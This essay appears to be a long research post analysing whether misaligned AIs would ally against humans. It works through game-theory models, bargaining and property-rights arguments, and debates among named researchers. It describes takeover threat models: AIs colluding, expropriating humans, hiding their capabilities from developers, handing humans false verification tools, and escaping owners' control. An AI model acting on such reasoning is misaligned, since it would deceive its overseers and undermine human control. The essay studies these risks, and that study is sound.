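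This is a good objection to the claim that AIs would attack weak humans out of fear. But humans could be harmless and still own land, energy, computers and the materials in their cities. Someone who accepts Barnett's point about fear might therefore still expect AIs to attack for gain. In simple terms, attacking humans is worthwhile if

V + T > K

where V is the value of what the AIs could take, T is the value of removing the human threat, and K is the cost of the attack. As humans become weaker, T falls, but K falls too.

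Suppose that while power is roughly even, the AIs value human property at 20 (V) and removing the human threat at 30 (T), but would suffer losses of 80 (K) in an attack. Attacking would leave them worse off by 30. If humans then became so weak that T fell to 2 and K to 5, the AIs would gain 17 by attacking. But if human property were worth only 2 to them, they would lose 1. Barnett's conclusion is therefore most plausible if human property is worth little to the AIs, or if taking it harms them in ways that don't lessen as humans weaken. Barnett thinks it does, because theft from humans could undermine property rights that also protect the AIs.

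AIs with more advanced technology might also find it easier to avoid humans. If an AI can build power stations in places where nobody lives, it has less reason to fight for existing ones. Greater ability makes attacking humans easier too, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

Bengio and colleagues are more pessimistic. They write that large imbalances of power between human groups have generally ended badly for the weaker side, and they compare AIs to an invasive species. Developers design AIs to do work that humans do, which could put the two in direct competition. An invasive species can displace a native one that poses no threat to it. But this comparison doesn't require an alliance either, because several AIs could displace humans while competing with one another.

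### When a common enemy helps cooperation

The alliance argument also relies on the more general idea that a common enemy makes others cooperate. De Jaegher (2021) reviews several explanations for this "common-enemy effect" in *Common-Enemy Effects*. The danger may make each participant's effort more important. Fighting another group may change how people behave towards their own. Players may form a coalition to win a contest, or help the enemies of their enemies because of social ties or because they expect help in return.

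*Cooperation and the common enemy effect* models the difference between a natural danger and a deliberate enemy. The players' protection against the natural danger depends on the sum of their efforts, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Their protection against the enemy depends on the smallest effort any of them makes, perhaps because the enemy can attack wherever the defence is weakest.

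In an invented example with two AIs, each loses 3 if it helps. Against a natural danger, each AI's help is worth 2 to itself and 2 to the other. Against a common enemy, protection is worth 4 to each AI but requires both to help.

| What the AIs do | Payoffs against a natural danger | Payoffs against a common enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Both help | 1 each | 1 each |
| Only one helps | −1 for the helper, 2 for the other | −3 for the helper, 0 for the other |
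| Neither helps | 0 each | 0 each |

When two AIs face the natural danger, each does better by not helping, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When they face the enemy, each should help if it expects the other to help. This is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is worthwhile only if everyone takes part. The game has two equilibria, one in which both help and one in which neither does, and an AI that helps alone does worse than before. A common enemy can therefore make cooperation possible, but does not guarantee it.

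A takeover would be a stag hunt if it required both the protein AI's scientific ability and the trading AI's money, because neither could then leave the work to the other. If the trading AI could succeed alone, the protein AI would have more reason to pass the buck.

A common enemy can also make cooperation less likely. *Collective action and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2016) compares a natural threat with an intelligent attacker. The difference matters when players must choose their defences openly before the attacker moves, which exposes anyone without a defence, and when the attacker can't commit to striking at random. Depending on the payoffs, an intelligent attacker can then make joint defence more likely or less likely, and it can make it less likely even when the players would be better off overall if they all defended. Humans who could commit to inspecting AIs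 at random might remove this difference between an intelligent attacker and a natural threat.

*Network disruption and the common-enemy effect* (Hoyer and De Jaegher, 2023) presents a related model in which players build links with one another and an enemy tries to break up their network. When links are expensive, the enemy's presence can stabilize an efficient network that would otherwise be unstable. Attempts to separate AIs could similarly give them a reason to form stronger connections, although the result depends on the cost of links and the enemy's options.

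Experiments suggest that rivalry can make people cooperate more even when they gain nothing material from it. Albertazzi, Gil-Gallen and Stringhi (2026), in *Unity through rivalry*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Some pairs also competed against another pair, but winning brought no extra money. In the first round, people cooperated 38.7 per cent of the time without a rival pair and 54.9 per cent with one. According to the paper, competition also shifted players from always refusing to cooperate towards strategies that start with cooperation.

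SPSP, a society of social psychologists, describes research in which having a common enemy led Israeli Jewish and Arab participants to categorise one another less by group, even while discussing the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Brooks, Onishi and colleagues at Kyoto University found in *Uniting against a common enemy* that chimpanzees also become more cohesive when they perceive a threat from outside their group. Charles Darwin had suggested that this tendency could have evolved in humans.

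AIs have no such evolutionary history. Models trained on human writing might pick up something similar, but these experiments can't show whether they would. An AI that acted only on its interests would help its enemy's enemy only if it expected to gain from doing so. Sunstein (2026), in *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend*, similarly argues that people should weigh the costs and benefits of treating an enemy's enemy as a friend. He thinks the proverb makes most sense in war.

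### After the enemy's defeat

According to *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, 26 coalitions have won wars since 1815, and in 12 of them at least two members later fought each other. Members of the other 14 stayed at peace with one another.

*Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* argues that changes in relative power can make the winners of a war abandon their settlement. But if the defeated side is still powerful and wants to overturn the result, the winners have a reason to stay at peace with each other. In the historical data, shifts in power within a winning coalition are associated with a higher chance of war between its members, but only when the defeated side is not too powerful.

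A complete victory over humans would therefore be risky for the protein AI. If one AI then grew faster than the other, nothing outside the alliance would discourage it from attacking its partner. Leaving humans some power could keep the AIs together, but it would also let humans recover or change sides. The AIs could avoid this problem if they found another way to guarantee their settlement.

Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Brothers in arms*, studied similar alliances in a laboratory. Players first fought a common opponent and then, if they won, might fight each other over the prize. Former allies fought each other harder than strangers did. Players also anticipated this fight, so they put less effort into defeating their opponent.

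In the experiments described in Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window*, allies who knew they would share the prize peacefully still put in only half as much combined effort as players who fought alone. The prospect of a later fight over the prize reduced their effort further. An alliance of AIs might therefore be weaker than its members' combined resources suggest, although a laboratory game is weak evidence of how large the effect would be for AIs.

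In another experiment, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) found that allies were more likely to fight if a peaceful settlement would give them unequal shares. Letting them declare they would not attack each other didn't help, because the declarations weren't binding. The trading AI and the protein AI might need unequal shares to reflect their different strengths, so they would have particular reason to want an enforceable promise.

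### Where states are a poor model for AIs

The comparison between AIs and states is weakest while humans are in control. In Waltz's theory, states have no authority above them. An AI in a company's data centre has owners who decide which computers it uses and whether it keeps running. Until it escapes their control, its power belongs largely to them. If the trading AI obeys its owners, its power of 5 should count on the human side. The theories therefore fit best once AIs have some independence, but by then humans may no longer be the greatest threat.

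Developers can also copy an AI. A country needs years to raise and train a generation of soldiers, but an AI with enough hardware could multiply quickly and upset any balance of power. Bengio and colleagues think copies of one superintelligence, or a superintelligence and its improved versions, are likely to share goals and might naturally collude. A thousand copies of the trading AI could then behave like one large state, and losing one copy would harm the group much less than losing independence harms a country.

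Retraining makes perceived intentions an especially unreliable guide. A country's aims can change after an election or a coup, but its allies will usually notice. If developers retrained the trading AI after it agreed to help the protein AI, it might have the same name and abilities the next day but want to report the plan.

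## Whether humans can be party to an agreement among AIs

An alliance between the protein AI and the trading AI would need promises that hold even if one of them grows faster or its developers retrain it. According to premise 4, AIs can make such promises to one another and humans cannot join in. Yudkowsky's prediction about 20 superintelligences relies on this premise. The argument needs both parts of it, because if AIs can't trust each other either, they have no advantage over humans as partners, and if humans can join on equal terms, an AI has no special reason to prefer another AI.

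### Talking faster and more often

Thane Ruthenis gives the least technical defence of the premise in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*. Its examples are oligarchs who fear and hate each other but still exploit the same population, and rival empires that have enslaved the same native peoples. Ruthenis attributes this to the powerful being able to communicate more easily with each other than with the weak. They can revise a bargain many times between meetings with the weaker party, and each revision is a chance to protect their own interests. The weaker party's interests are left out because it is rarely there to defend them, even if nobody set out to exclude it.

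Ruthenis illustrates this with a pre-industrial tribe whose land attracts two industrial nations that hate each other more than they dislike the tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection, and that nation seriously considers it. But its diplomats meet their rivals many times before they next meet the tribe, and they hint at the offer to win small advantages. The rivals become suspicious, so a trap is less likely to work. Once everyone knows about the scheme, the rivals make a better offer than the tribe can, and the two nations exploit the tribe together.

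A commenter objected that colonial history mostly went differently. Colonial powers raced each other for territory and cooperated very little, while native peoples sided with one power or another. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised ended up better off. The commenter hadn't claimed that they generally did, but thought their choice of allies mattered. The Cherokees, for example, fared much better than the Susquehannock and the Pequot.

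The Iroquois did roughly what Ruthenis's tribe attempts. According to Macmillan's *The “Four Indian Kings” in London, 1710*, a promised English alliance failed them, and in 1693 a French force and its Native allies burned all three Mohawk villages. The Iroquois then began to use the English and French empires as counterweights to each other. In 1701 they allied with both and declared they would stay neutral if the two fought again. Their leverage came from the rivalry between the empires, so they could rely on it only while that rivalry lasted.

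These cases support Ruthenis's pessimism about the weak more than they support the claim that the strong will cooperate. But Ruthenis's mechanism doesn't require hostility. Something like it has already happened on a small scale. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions bots that were meant to improve discussions in an online forum but instead talked among themselves and sidelined the human participants. It suggests that AIs may choose to deal with one another because they are available, cheap, compatible and quick to respond.

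Negotiating speed matters more when agreements are binding. In the earlier game where any two parties could seize a prize of 100, the party left out could always make a better offer, so the bidding could go on forever. Suppose humans can make one offer a week and the AIs can exchange one every minute. If the AIs sign a binding deal on Monday, a better human offer the following Monday comes too late. If nobody can make a binding deal, the human offer can still tempt one of the AIs to change sides, unless the AIs have already carried out their plan.

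### A seat at the table and a poor deal

Humans might also take part in the negotiations and do badly. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a bargain in which each side gets at least what it would have if talks failed. The sides divide the gains from agreement according to their bargaining power, which includes patience, speed and the ability to commit.

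In a simplified example, humans and an AI have 100 to divide. If talks fail, humans keep 10 and the AI keeps 40, so an agreement is worth an extra 50. With equal bargaining power, they split that extra 50 evenly, and humans end up with 35 and the AI with 65. If the AI can claim 90 per cent of it, humans end up with only 15. They should still accept, because 15 is better than 10. But if they had 30 before the AI existed, this peaceful agreement leaves them worse off than if they had never built the AI.

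If several AIs competed for human partners, humans would get a larger share of the resources. Mohseni finds that AIs that don't care about humans will give them at most the part of their output that depends on human cooperation. An AI that could do 80 per cent as well alone would give humans at most 20 per cent of the resources, however many other AIs were competing. This limit is based on what humans add to production, so an AI that needed human help to survive an attack by another AI might give more.

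AIs could also play humans off against each other. In Mohseni's model, if an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical human groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal. A country or company that controls something AIs can't get elsewhere is in a much stronger position, but this may not help anyone else.

### Agreements that only AIs could check

Ruthenis also describes stronger arguments for premise 4 and finds them plausible, though unnecessary. One is that AIs could predict each other. There are many ways to reason badly, but very good reasoners should become more alike. Each AI could therefore infer, without discussing it with the others, that if it decided to cooperate and share the gains honestly, they would decide the same.

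Ruthenis compares this to police questioning three suspects separately. Two know each other well enough that each can guess the alibi the other will choose. The third doesn't know them well and tells a different story, so he looks like the liar, even though the first two had no wish to harm him.

For prediction to produce cooperation, each AI must think that its own choice is closely linked to the other's. Suppose each gets 50 if both keep a deal and 10 if both break it, while an AI that betrays an honest partner gets 90 and leaves the partner with nothing. Let q be the chance that the other AI makes the same choice. Keeping the deal is better if

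50q > 10q + 90(1 − q)

which means that q must be above about 69 per cent. An AI that was certain of its partner's honesty, but saw no link between their choices, would betray it and take the 90. Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent should count this kind of link as a reason to act.

AIs that reason alike might still disagree about terms. The trading AI could think it fair to divide resources in proportion to power, while the protein AI insisted on an equal split. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, most work on coordination between unfamiliar AIs concerns simple games in which the players want the same thing. Coordination can be much harder when the players' interests partly conflict.

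The other two claims, which also appear in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, are that AIs could inspect one another's workings and that they could jointly build a successor they all trust. In Ruthenis's version, the successor's values would be a weighted sum of the builders' values, and the builders would give it all their resources once humans were out of the way. Humans couldn't take part because they wouldn't know how to specify their own values or check whether the successor had them.

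An AI that had solved this problem could give humans the solution, but Ruthenis thinks it would have no reason to share the universe with another party. It could also give them a false solution. If humans could tell a false solution from a real one, they could build an aligned AI themselves and wouldn't need the bargain.

A very capable AI might predict humans well even if they couldn't predict it. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a traveller stranded in the desert promises to pay a driver once she has taken him to town. He has a reason to be honest because she can read his face. If she couldn't, she might leave everyone in the desert or give everyone a lift, and an honest traveller would do no better than a liar either way. Similarly, trusting an AI gives it a reason to keep its word only if humans can tell when it wouldn't, or can punish it afterwards for breaking its word.

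### Obstacles to trust among AIs

In *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026, Guive Assadi accepts that AIs will probably coordinate better than people do but doubts that they will act like a single agent. He cites two obstacles from bargaining theory that remain even for fully rational parties. The parties may have private information that they can't reveal without losing an advantage, and they may be unable to bind their future selves.

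Assadi also doubts that inspection would solve these problems. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, which makes them more like brains than like software whose behaviour one can prove. The protein AI could share all its weights, and the trading AI might still be unable to predict whether the protein AI would keep a promise. Assadi isn't sure that sharing weights gives AIs an advantage over humans, since human brains can be scanned.

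The comparison with brain scans probably understates what one can learn from a network's weights. Anyone who has them can make an exact copy of the AI and test it in thousands of invented situations. At present, mostly developers have this access, and a rival company's AI normally can't see those weights at all. Humans therefore start with better access, and AIs would have an advantage only if they could get the weights and understand them better than human researchers can with their own tools.

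Assadi finds a jointly designed enforcer, or "treaty bot", the most intriguing of the proposed methods. But one party could secretly build in a weakness that a less sophisticated party might be unable to find. Humans would have the same problem. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese AI is months behind its American partner, so it would have good reason to worry about what the more capable AI had put into their joint successor. Perhaps only a small group of AIs could check such a treaty, and weaker AIs would be excluded along with humans.

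Ruthenis acknowledges that each AI might try to sabotage the joint successor in its own favour, but argues that humans sometimes manage to agree on international treaties, so superintelligences surely could. But governments sign treaties without reading each other's minds. If AIs relied on similar methods, such as monitoring and gradual exchange, it would be less obvious why humans could never take part.

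AIs may have a better answer to the problem of private information. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes "unravelling" arguments, in which rational agents voluntarily reveal what they know because others will draw conclusions from their silence. Suppose the trading AI's power is a whole number from 1 to 5, and it can prove the figure. If its power is 5, it will prove this, because the protein AI might otherwise assume the average, 3. Silence would then mean that its power was at most 4, so an AI with 4 would also want to prove it. The same reasoning applies to 3 and 2, so only an AI with a power of 1 has nothing to gain from revealing it.

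This works only if the proof is reliable and revealing it does no harm. DiGiovanni and Clifton show, in work discussed in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, that agents can reach better outcomes if they can reveal information on the condition that it won't be used against them. They suggest that AIs might find this easier than people do, partly because AIs consist of machine-readable code. But Assadi's point about opaque networks applies here too, because a machine may be able to read code that nobody understands.

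An AI may want to look weaker to humans than it is. Mohseni considers a case in which humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such AIs are not too common, and they lose little by hiding their ability compared with what they expect to gain by continuing to run, all of them will hide it, whether or not they are aligned. This is a problem for the trading AI, which needs to prove its strength to the protein AI, because the protein AI could pass the proof on to humans.

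Assadi also argues that a party that is better at coordinating won't necessarily exploit one that is worse at it. Amazon has complex contracts and systems for organising hundreds of thousands of people, and a man selling ice cream on the beach has nothing comparable, yet he is safe from Amazon. So weak and strong parties can live under the same rules. But those rules come from a state that can also punish Amazon, and the AIs in the alliance argument are trying to remove the equivalent authority.

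### The 2025 exchange on who can make credible offers

*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, July 2025) is an annotated repost of an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin argued that defensive technology could make the takeover in *AI 2027* much less certain. In the comments, Lukas Finnveden wrote that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one, would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together.

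A commenter called GideonF objected that one AI might do better by using humans' resources to defeat two others and keeping 80 per cent of the universe than by dividing it three ways with them. Ruthenis replied that humans couldn't enforce or verify such a deal, so the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful. Ruthenis added that if humans asked the AI for tools to check its promises, it would give them tools that didn't work.

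In another thread, Tom Davidson asked why AIs would collude with each other rather than with some group of humans. A single AI faction that sided with humans could expose all the others. Humans can also make offers openly and use courts and laws that they are committed to upholding. Conspiring AIs can't use those institutions, and because they plan to break the law and lie to humans, their promises to each other are less credible. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after undermining the rule of law.

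Finnveden supported making offers to AIs but doubted that this would reliably prevent a takeover. Even if offering AIs a large share of all future resources would work, Finnveden thought it less than 50 per cent likely that humans would do it. Davidson answered that a few people could make an offer without all of humanity agreeing, and that the offer needn't be large if the AI values each extra resource less than the one before.

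An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an AI thinks a joint takeover has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding and giving it half of all resources. Failure is worth nothing to it. The table gives the share of resources that humans would have to offer to make a deal worth as much to the AI as attempting the takeover. In the formulas, x is the share an AI receives.

| Value of a share x to the AI | If humans are certain to pay | If there is a 75% chance they pay | If there is a 50% chance they pay |
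|---|---|---|---|
| x (always wants more) | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| √x (wants more, but less strongly) | 18% | 32% | 72% |
| x^0.1 (a small share nearly satisfies it) | 0.3% | 5% | No offer is enough |

A very small offer can satisfy an AI that wants little, but only if the AI trusts humans to deliver. Such an AI mainly cares about the chance of getting anything at all, so even an offer of everything can't make up for a promise it considers unreliable. Davidson's argument about courts is therefore especially important for the AIs whose demands humans could most easily meet.

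Finnveden pointed out that a few individuals would have trouble giving an AI anything secure. Without a government's help, they couldn't grant it legal rights that others were unlikely to reverse, or give it the means to severely punish humans who cheated it. An AI with modest wants might be happy with a large bitcoin wallet, though.

Finnveden also thought that humans would eventually be unable to judge which AI faction was misaligned, or which technical proposals would really leave humans in charge. Davidson hoped for evidence humans could understand, such as experiments showing that an AI knew the right answer and withheld it. But Davidson accepted that plotting AIs might choose only plans too complicated for another AI to explain to humans, though this would at least limit their options.

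This objection is strongest when humans have to give an AI power first and trust it afterwards. GideonF's bargain has this problem, since an AI that had defeated its rivals could take the remaining 20 per cent as well. If an AI gives humans evidence they can check and they reward it later, they don't need to know its intentions, because the AI has to trust them. So humans can more easily take part in agreements that leave them in control than in ones that give control away.

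Finnveden didn't expect AIs to rely on promises either, and thought they would try to make sure that each still had bargaining power after the takeover. In the earlier example of AIs robbing humans, each AI ended up with 5.5, so neither could rob the other. Finnveden said a coordinated takeover would seem meaningfully less likely given evidence that such arrangements were very difficult. Davidson replied that humans could also create shared bargaining power and use the law, though AIs might be more willing to make the effort. Davidson came to accept that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to pursue useful deals, while humans might not be.

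### Capability and institutions

| Advantage in bargaining | What it depends on | Who is likely to have it early on |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging many offers quickly | AI capability, and AIs' freedom to communicate | AIs, if humans let them communicate |
| Access to an AI's weights | Ownership and security | Its developers |
| Understanding what the weights mean | AI capability and research tools | Possibly nobody |
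| Building a successor that keeps a treaty | AI capability | Nobody |
| Negotiating openly and signing enforceable contracts | Human institutions | Humans |

The advantages that depend on AI capability should grow as AIs improve. Human institutions won't automatically weaken at the same rate, but they are useful only if someone can enforce their decisions. A court order against the trading AI has little effect if no one can switch the AI off or take its money. Mohseni argues that if AIs become too powerful for humans to constrain, either another AI must enforce the law or the constraint must be inside the AI itself. In either case, people's safety again depends on whether an AI is aligned.

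But AIs may also lose if humans can't trust them. Suppose humans and an AI currently divide 100 units of resources, with 40 for humans and 60 for the AI. Further development would raise the total to 200, but humans expect the stronger AI to leave them only 15, so they halt development. If the AI could guarantee them 50, it would keep 150 and both sides would gain. An AI whose development humans can still halt therefore has a reason to help them find a promise they can check, although it would gain even more from a promise that only looked reliable.

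This reason disappears once humans can no longer halt the AI. Mohseni therefore recommends that humans create ways to bind AIs to future terms while they still have leverage. The terms would reflect each side's bargaining power at that time, but they would have to remain enforceable against an AI that might later be able to outthink whoever enforces them.

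## Taking humans' property or trading with them

Even if AIs could make a binding agreement with one another that excluded humans, they would need a reason to use it against humans. According to premise 5, they would have one because they would gain more by expropriating humans (taking their property without consent or payment) than by trading with them. Much of the dispute about this premise is over what the AIs would later lose by expropriating humans.

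### The case for taking

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, proposed letting AIs own property and sign contracts. An AI of roughly human ability that wanted only paperclips could then earn money and buy them, whereas theft might get it switched off. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that the AI would get more paperclips if it could own property and also commit crimes without being caught. He wrote that if AIs don't care about humans, there is "a possible Pareto-improvement for all AIs", in which they agree to wipe out humans and take what humans own.

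A Pareto improvement makes at least one member of a group better off and nobody in the group worse off. Suppose the trading AI owns 45 per cent of everything, the protein AI 35 per cent and humans 20 per cent. If the AIs take the humans' 20 per cent and split it equally, they end up with 55 and 45 per cent. Both gain, and neither has to give the other anything. This is a Pareto improvement only if the group consists of the two AIs and excludes humans.

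The argument that AIs would take humans' property holds if the property keeps its value, if it is worth more than the AIs would lose by taking it, and if the AIs' own 80 per cent is as safe afterwards as before. Byrnes also assumes that very competent, selfish AIs would manage to agree to take it.

### War and the bargains that could replace it

Barnett appealed to the political scientist James Fearon, whose work is the usual starting point for asking when a fight is worthwhile. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argued that under very broad conditions there are settlements that rational states would all prefer to a costly and risky war. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this "bargaining model" to AIs and humans.

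In the model, two sides divide resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the winner gets everything. A coalition of AIs with a chance p of winning, for which war has a cost c, prefers war to peace when

p − c > s

where s is its share of the resources under peace. Goldstein writes the value of war as p(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the resources that war destroys, but the results are similar.

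Suppose p is 0.9 and c is 0.1. War is then worth 0.8 to the AIs, or 0.81 in Goldstein's version if it destroys a tenth of the resources. The AIs prefer war if they would own half of everything under peace, but they prefer peace if they would own 99 per cent, because they would then be risking 99 per cent to gain 1 per cent.

The peaceful share should include what the AIs expect to own later. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi predicts that AIs will come to control most property without a war, because they will command higher wages than humans and invest the money. Suppose the AIs own half of everything now and expect to own 99 per cent later, and they give the later period nine-tenths of the weight. Peace is then worth

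0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.941

which is more than 0.8. Patient AIs might therefore go on trading even though they would probably win a war.

The model doesn't predict war even when the AIs would rather fight than keep what they have. Suppose humans have a 0.1 chance of winning a war and would suffer losses of 0.05 from fighting it, so war is worth 0.05 to them. Any division that gives the AIs between 80 and 95 per cent would then be better for both sides than war. If the AIs start with half, humans can avoid a war by handing over slightly more than 30 per cent of everything.

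Byrnes calls this kind of settlement extortion. He adds that an AI could repeat the threat five minutes later, and that over time war would become less risky for AIs and humans would have less to offer.

| AIs' chance of winning | Cost of war to the AIs | Share the AIs need to prefer peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 98% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

Barnett answered that extortion might happen but would not leave humans worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would make the economy so much larger. If total wealth grew a hundredfold, 2 per cent of it would be twice today's total. This is a good reply to the case in the third row of the table, but not to the case in the last row, where humans keep nothing.

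The two sides might also fail to reach a bargain that would benefit them both. Goldstein thinks AIs and humans are especially likely to disagree about who would win, because they have never fought and nobody can convert an AI's test scores into a chance of victory. If humans thought the AIs had only an even chance of winning, they would value war at 0.45 and refuse to let the AIs have more than 55 per cent, while the AIs would still demand 80 per cent.

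A commitment problem can also cause war. Humans who expect AIs to grow stronger may prefer to attack while they still have a chance. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Compromise over whether AIs may improve themselves would be especially hard, because even a limited right to do so would make them stronger in the next negotiation.

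Goldstein limits the analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. When one side is vastly stronger, it loses almost nothing by fighting, which he compares to people stepping on anthills. Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences would be in the last row of the table, so the usual reason to expect a bargain would not protect humans from them.

### Diminishing returns to resources

These calculations assume that an AI values each extra resource as much as the last. If each extra resource is worth less to it than the last, a guaranteed share becomes more attractive than a gamble on everything.

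The table compares three AIs that each value complete control at 1 and defeat at 0. With a 0.9 chance of winning and losses of 0.1 from fighting, war is worth 0.8 to each of them. In the last column, the chance of winning is 0.99 and the losses from fighting are 0.01, so war is worth 0.98.

| Value of a share x to the AI | Value of half of everything | Share needed for peace if war is worth 0.8 | Share needed for peace if war is worth 0.98 |
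|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.50 | 80% | 98% |
| √x | 0.71 | 64% | 96% |
| x^0.1 | 0.93 | 11% | 82% |

If peace would give each AI a share of one half, the first two AIs prefer war and the third prefers peace. If the share is 99 per cent, all three prefer peace. But the share that the third AI demands rises from 11 to 82 per cent as victory becomes more certain. Diminishing returns only make an AI less willing to gamble, so all three would take everything if they were certain to succeed and would lose nothing by trying.

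For AIs that want little, Redwood Research's essay *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (March 2026) proposes that developers give them things that are easy to provide, such as a high score from a grader, as long as nobody catches them undermining human control. Such an AI would have little reason to attempt a takeover unless it was more confident that it would succeed than that its developers would keep their promise. The essay warns that the AI might also have larger ambitions, and that satisfying its simpler wants would leave it free to concentrate on them.

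In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues against the hope that AIs would leave humans' resources alone because humans need so little. Earth receives about 0.00000005 per cent of the Sun's light. Asking a superintelligence that was collecting the rest to leave Earth its sunlight would be like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. He would refuse, even though he would never miss the money. Humans couldn't expect to buy the sunlight either, just as Arnault wouldn't pay $77 for a biscuit, even one worth that much to him, if he could get one more cheaply elsewhere.

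Yudkowsky compares humans asking AIs to leave them sunlight to a stranger asking Bernard Arnault for $77. He is right that people often refuse requests they could grant with almost no loss. But humans already have the sunlight, so taking it would be more like Arnault robbing a stranger of $77, which he doesn't do. The analogy works only if the AIs don't regard the sunlight as belonging to humans.

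### Why robbing humans might endanger AIs

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs would have a selfish reason to respect human ownership. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI developers and so benefits from continued AI development. Unlike Peter Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights, his argument doesn't require AIs to need human workers. Humans could do no useful work and live on income from land and shares.

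Assadi begins with Alaska, where property is worth roughly $1 trillion, not counting what the federal government owns. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they don't take the property mainly because doing so would make everyone else worry about being next. People who expect to lose what they earn work and invest less, so even those whose property was never taken would find less to buy.

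Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The government nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and eliminated private trade. He says industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, while Moscow and Petrograd (now St Petersburg) lost almost 60 per cent of their people.

Russia was also fighting a civil war after years of world war, so the policy can't explain all of this. A more important difference is that the Bolsheviks took food from the people who grew it. AIs that robbed retired humans would be taking from people who produced nothing, and the AIs that did the work might still expect to keep their earnings.

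Assadi answers that AIs become obsolete too. He imagines three classes of AI, A, B and C, in increasing order of capability. All three do useful work, while humans do none. If the AIs take everything from humans because humans are no longer useful, the A AIs can see that the same may happen to them. Better systems will one day do their jobs, leaving them, like humans, with savings but no work.

Suppose the A AIs have savings worth 20 and humans own 12. The three classes of AIs could take the humans' property and divide it equally, which would raise the A AIs' wealth to 24. Assuming their savings would otherwise be safe, taking part is a mistake for the A AIs if it raises the chance that later AIs will take everything they have by more than about 17 percentage points. The C AIs might make the same calculation when they see a more capable D class coming.

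Assadi describes secure property as a focal point, which AIs could respect without liking or fearing humans. Taking humans' property could also disrupt financial markets that the AIs use. If the protein AI had lent money to a human-owned power company and the trading AI seized the company, the protein AI might never be repaid.

### Whether the AIs would be next

Filan first objected in the interview that property rights are useful because they help productive agents work together and give them a reason to invest, so humans who produce nothing could lose their rights without much loss to anyone else. He added that Alaskans resemble other Americans and could fight back, so robbing them would bring heavier losses and cause more alarm. Assadi replied that weak groups, such as insurgents, often do a lot of damage before they lose, but he didn't base his argument on this.

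Filan also doubted that the A AIs would be next, because the other AIs have a reason to keep them while they do useful work. If only those who did no useful work lost their property, no AI that was still working would be threatened. Assadi answered that such a rule would threaten any AI that expects to stop working before it has spent its savings.

Filan found this plausible as long as AI keeps improving. But improvement might eventually stop, or AIs might upgrade themselves forever. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded as well. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade, since people could design them for it, while nobody designed the human brain.

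Some AIs might then never become obsolete, so Filan imagined a world in which these AIs do 60 per cent of the work and less capable ones do 40 per cent. Assadi suggested that if the strongest AIs took humans' property, the weaker ones might go on strike or demand higher wages.

Suppose the strongest AIs pay the weaker AIs 40 a year and would gain 5 a year by taking human property. If the theft frightened the weaker AIs into demanding 10 per cent more pay, this would cost the strongest AIs 4 a year, and the theft would still be profitable. A 15 per cent rise would cost them 6, so they would lose money. If human property brought in only 1 a year, a 3 per cent rise would be enough to make the theft unprofitable. The argument against taking human property therefore gets stronger as humans' share shrinks, provided the weaker AIs are just as alarmed by a small theft as by a large one.

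Filan replied that the strongest AIs could also kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Americans who conquered Alaska could not fill it with copies of themselves, so he thought conquest should be more tempting for AIs. Assadi said that computers are easier to destroy than land, so the weaker AIs could wreck their data centre before anyone captured it. He also thought that small, simple AIs might always be best for some repetitive jobs, in which case the conquerors would just have to build more of them. Filan expected the owners of valuable computers to protect them better, and both left the question open.

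If the strongest AIs can easily replace the weaker ones, the weaker ones have good reason to fear being next. But their fear does little to protect humans, because the strongest AIs can ignore a strike. Assadi's argument works best when the weaker AIs are vulnerable enough to worry but the strongest AIs still need them.

### Hens, ants and pigs

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that robbing humans wouldn't damage an AI's reputation with other AIs, just as people don't consider a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen. They add that people didn't respect the property of dodos or even, until relatively recently, of humans from other cultures.

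One of Assadi's own examples supports this last point. President Andrew Jackson's administration took the Cherokees' land despite the federal government's treaties with them. Assadi considers this irrational as well as unjust, because other tribes could no longer trust American offers, and the resulting wars were costly. But the settlers kept respecting one another's property. Those who lost trust were mostly other Native peoples, who had good reason to think they would be next. By analogy, robbing humans would alarm AIs that saw themselves as similar to humans in some relevant way, but might not alarm other AIs.

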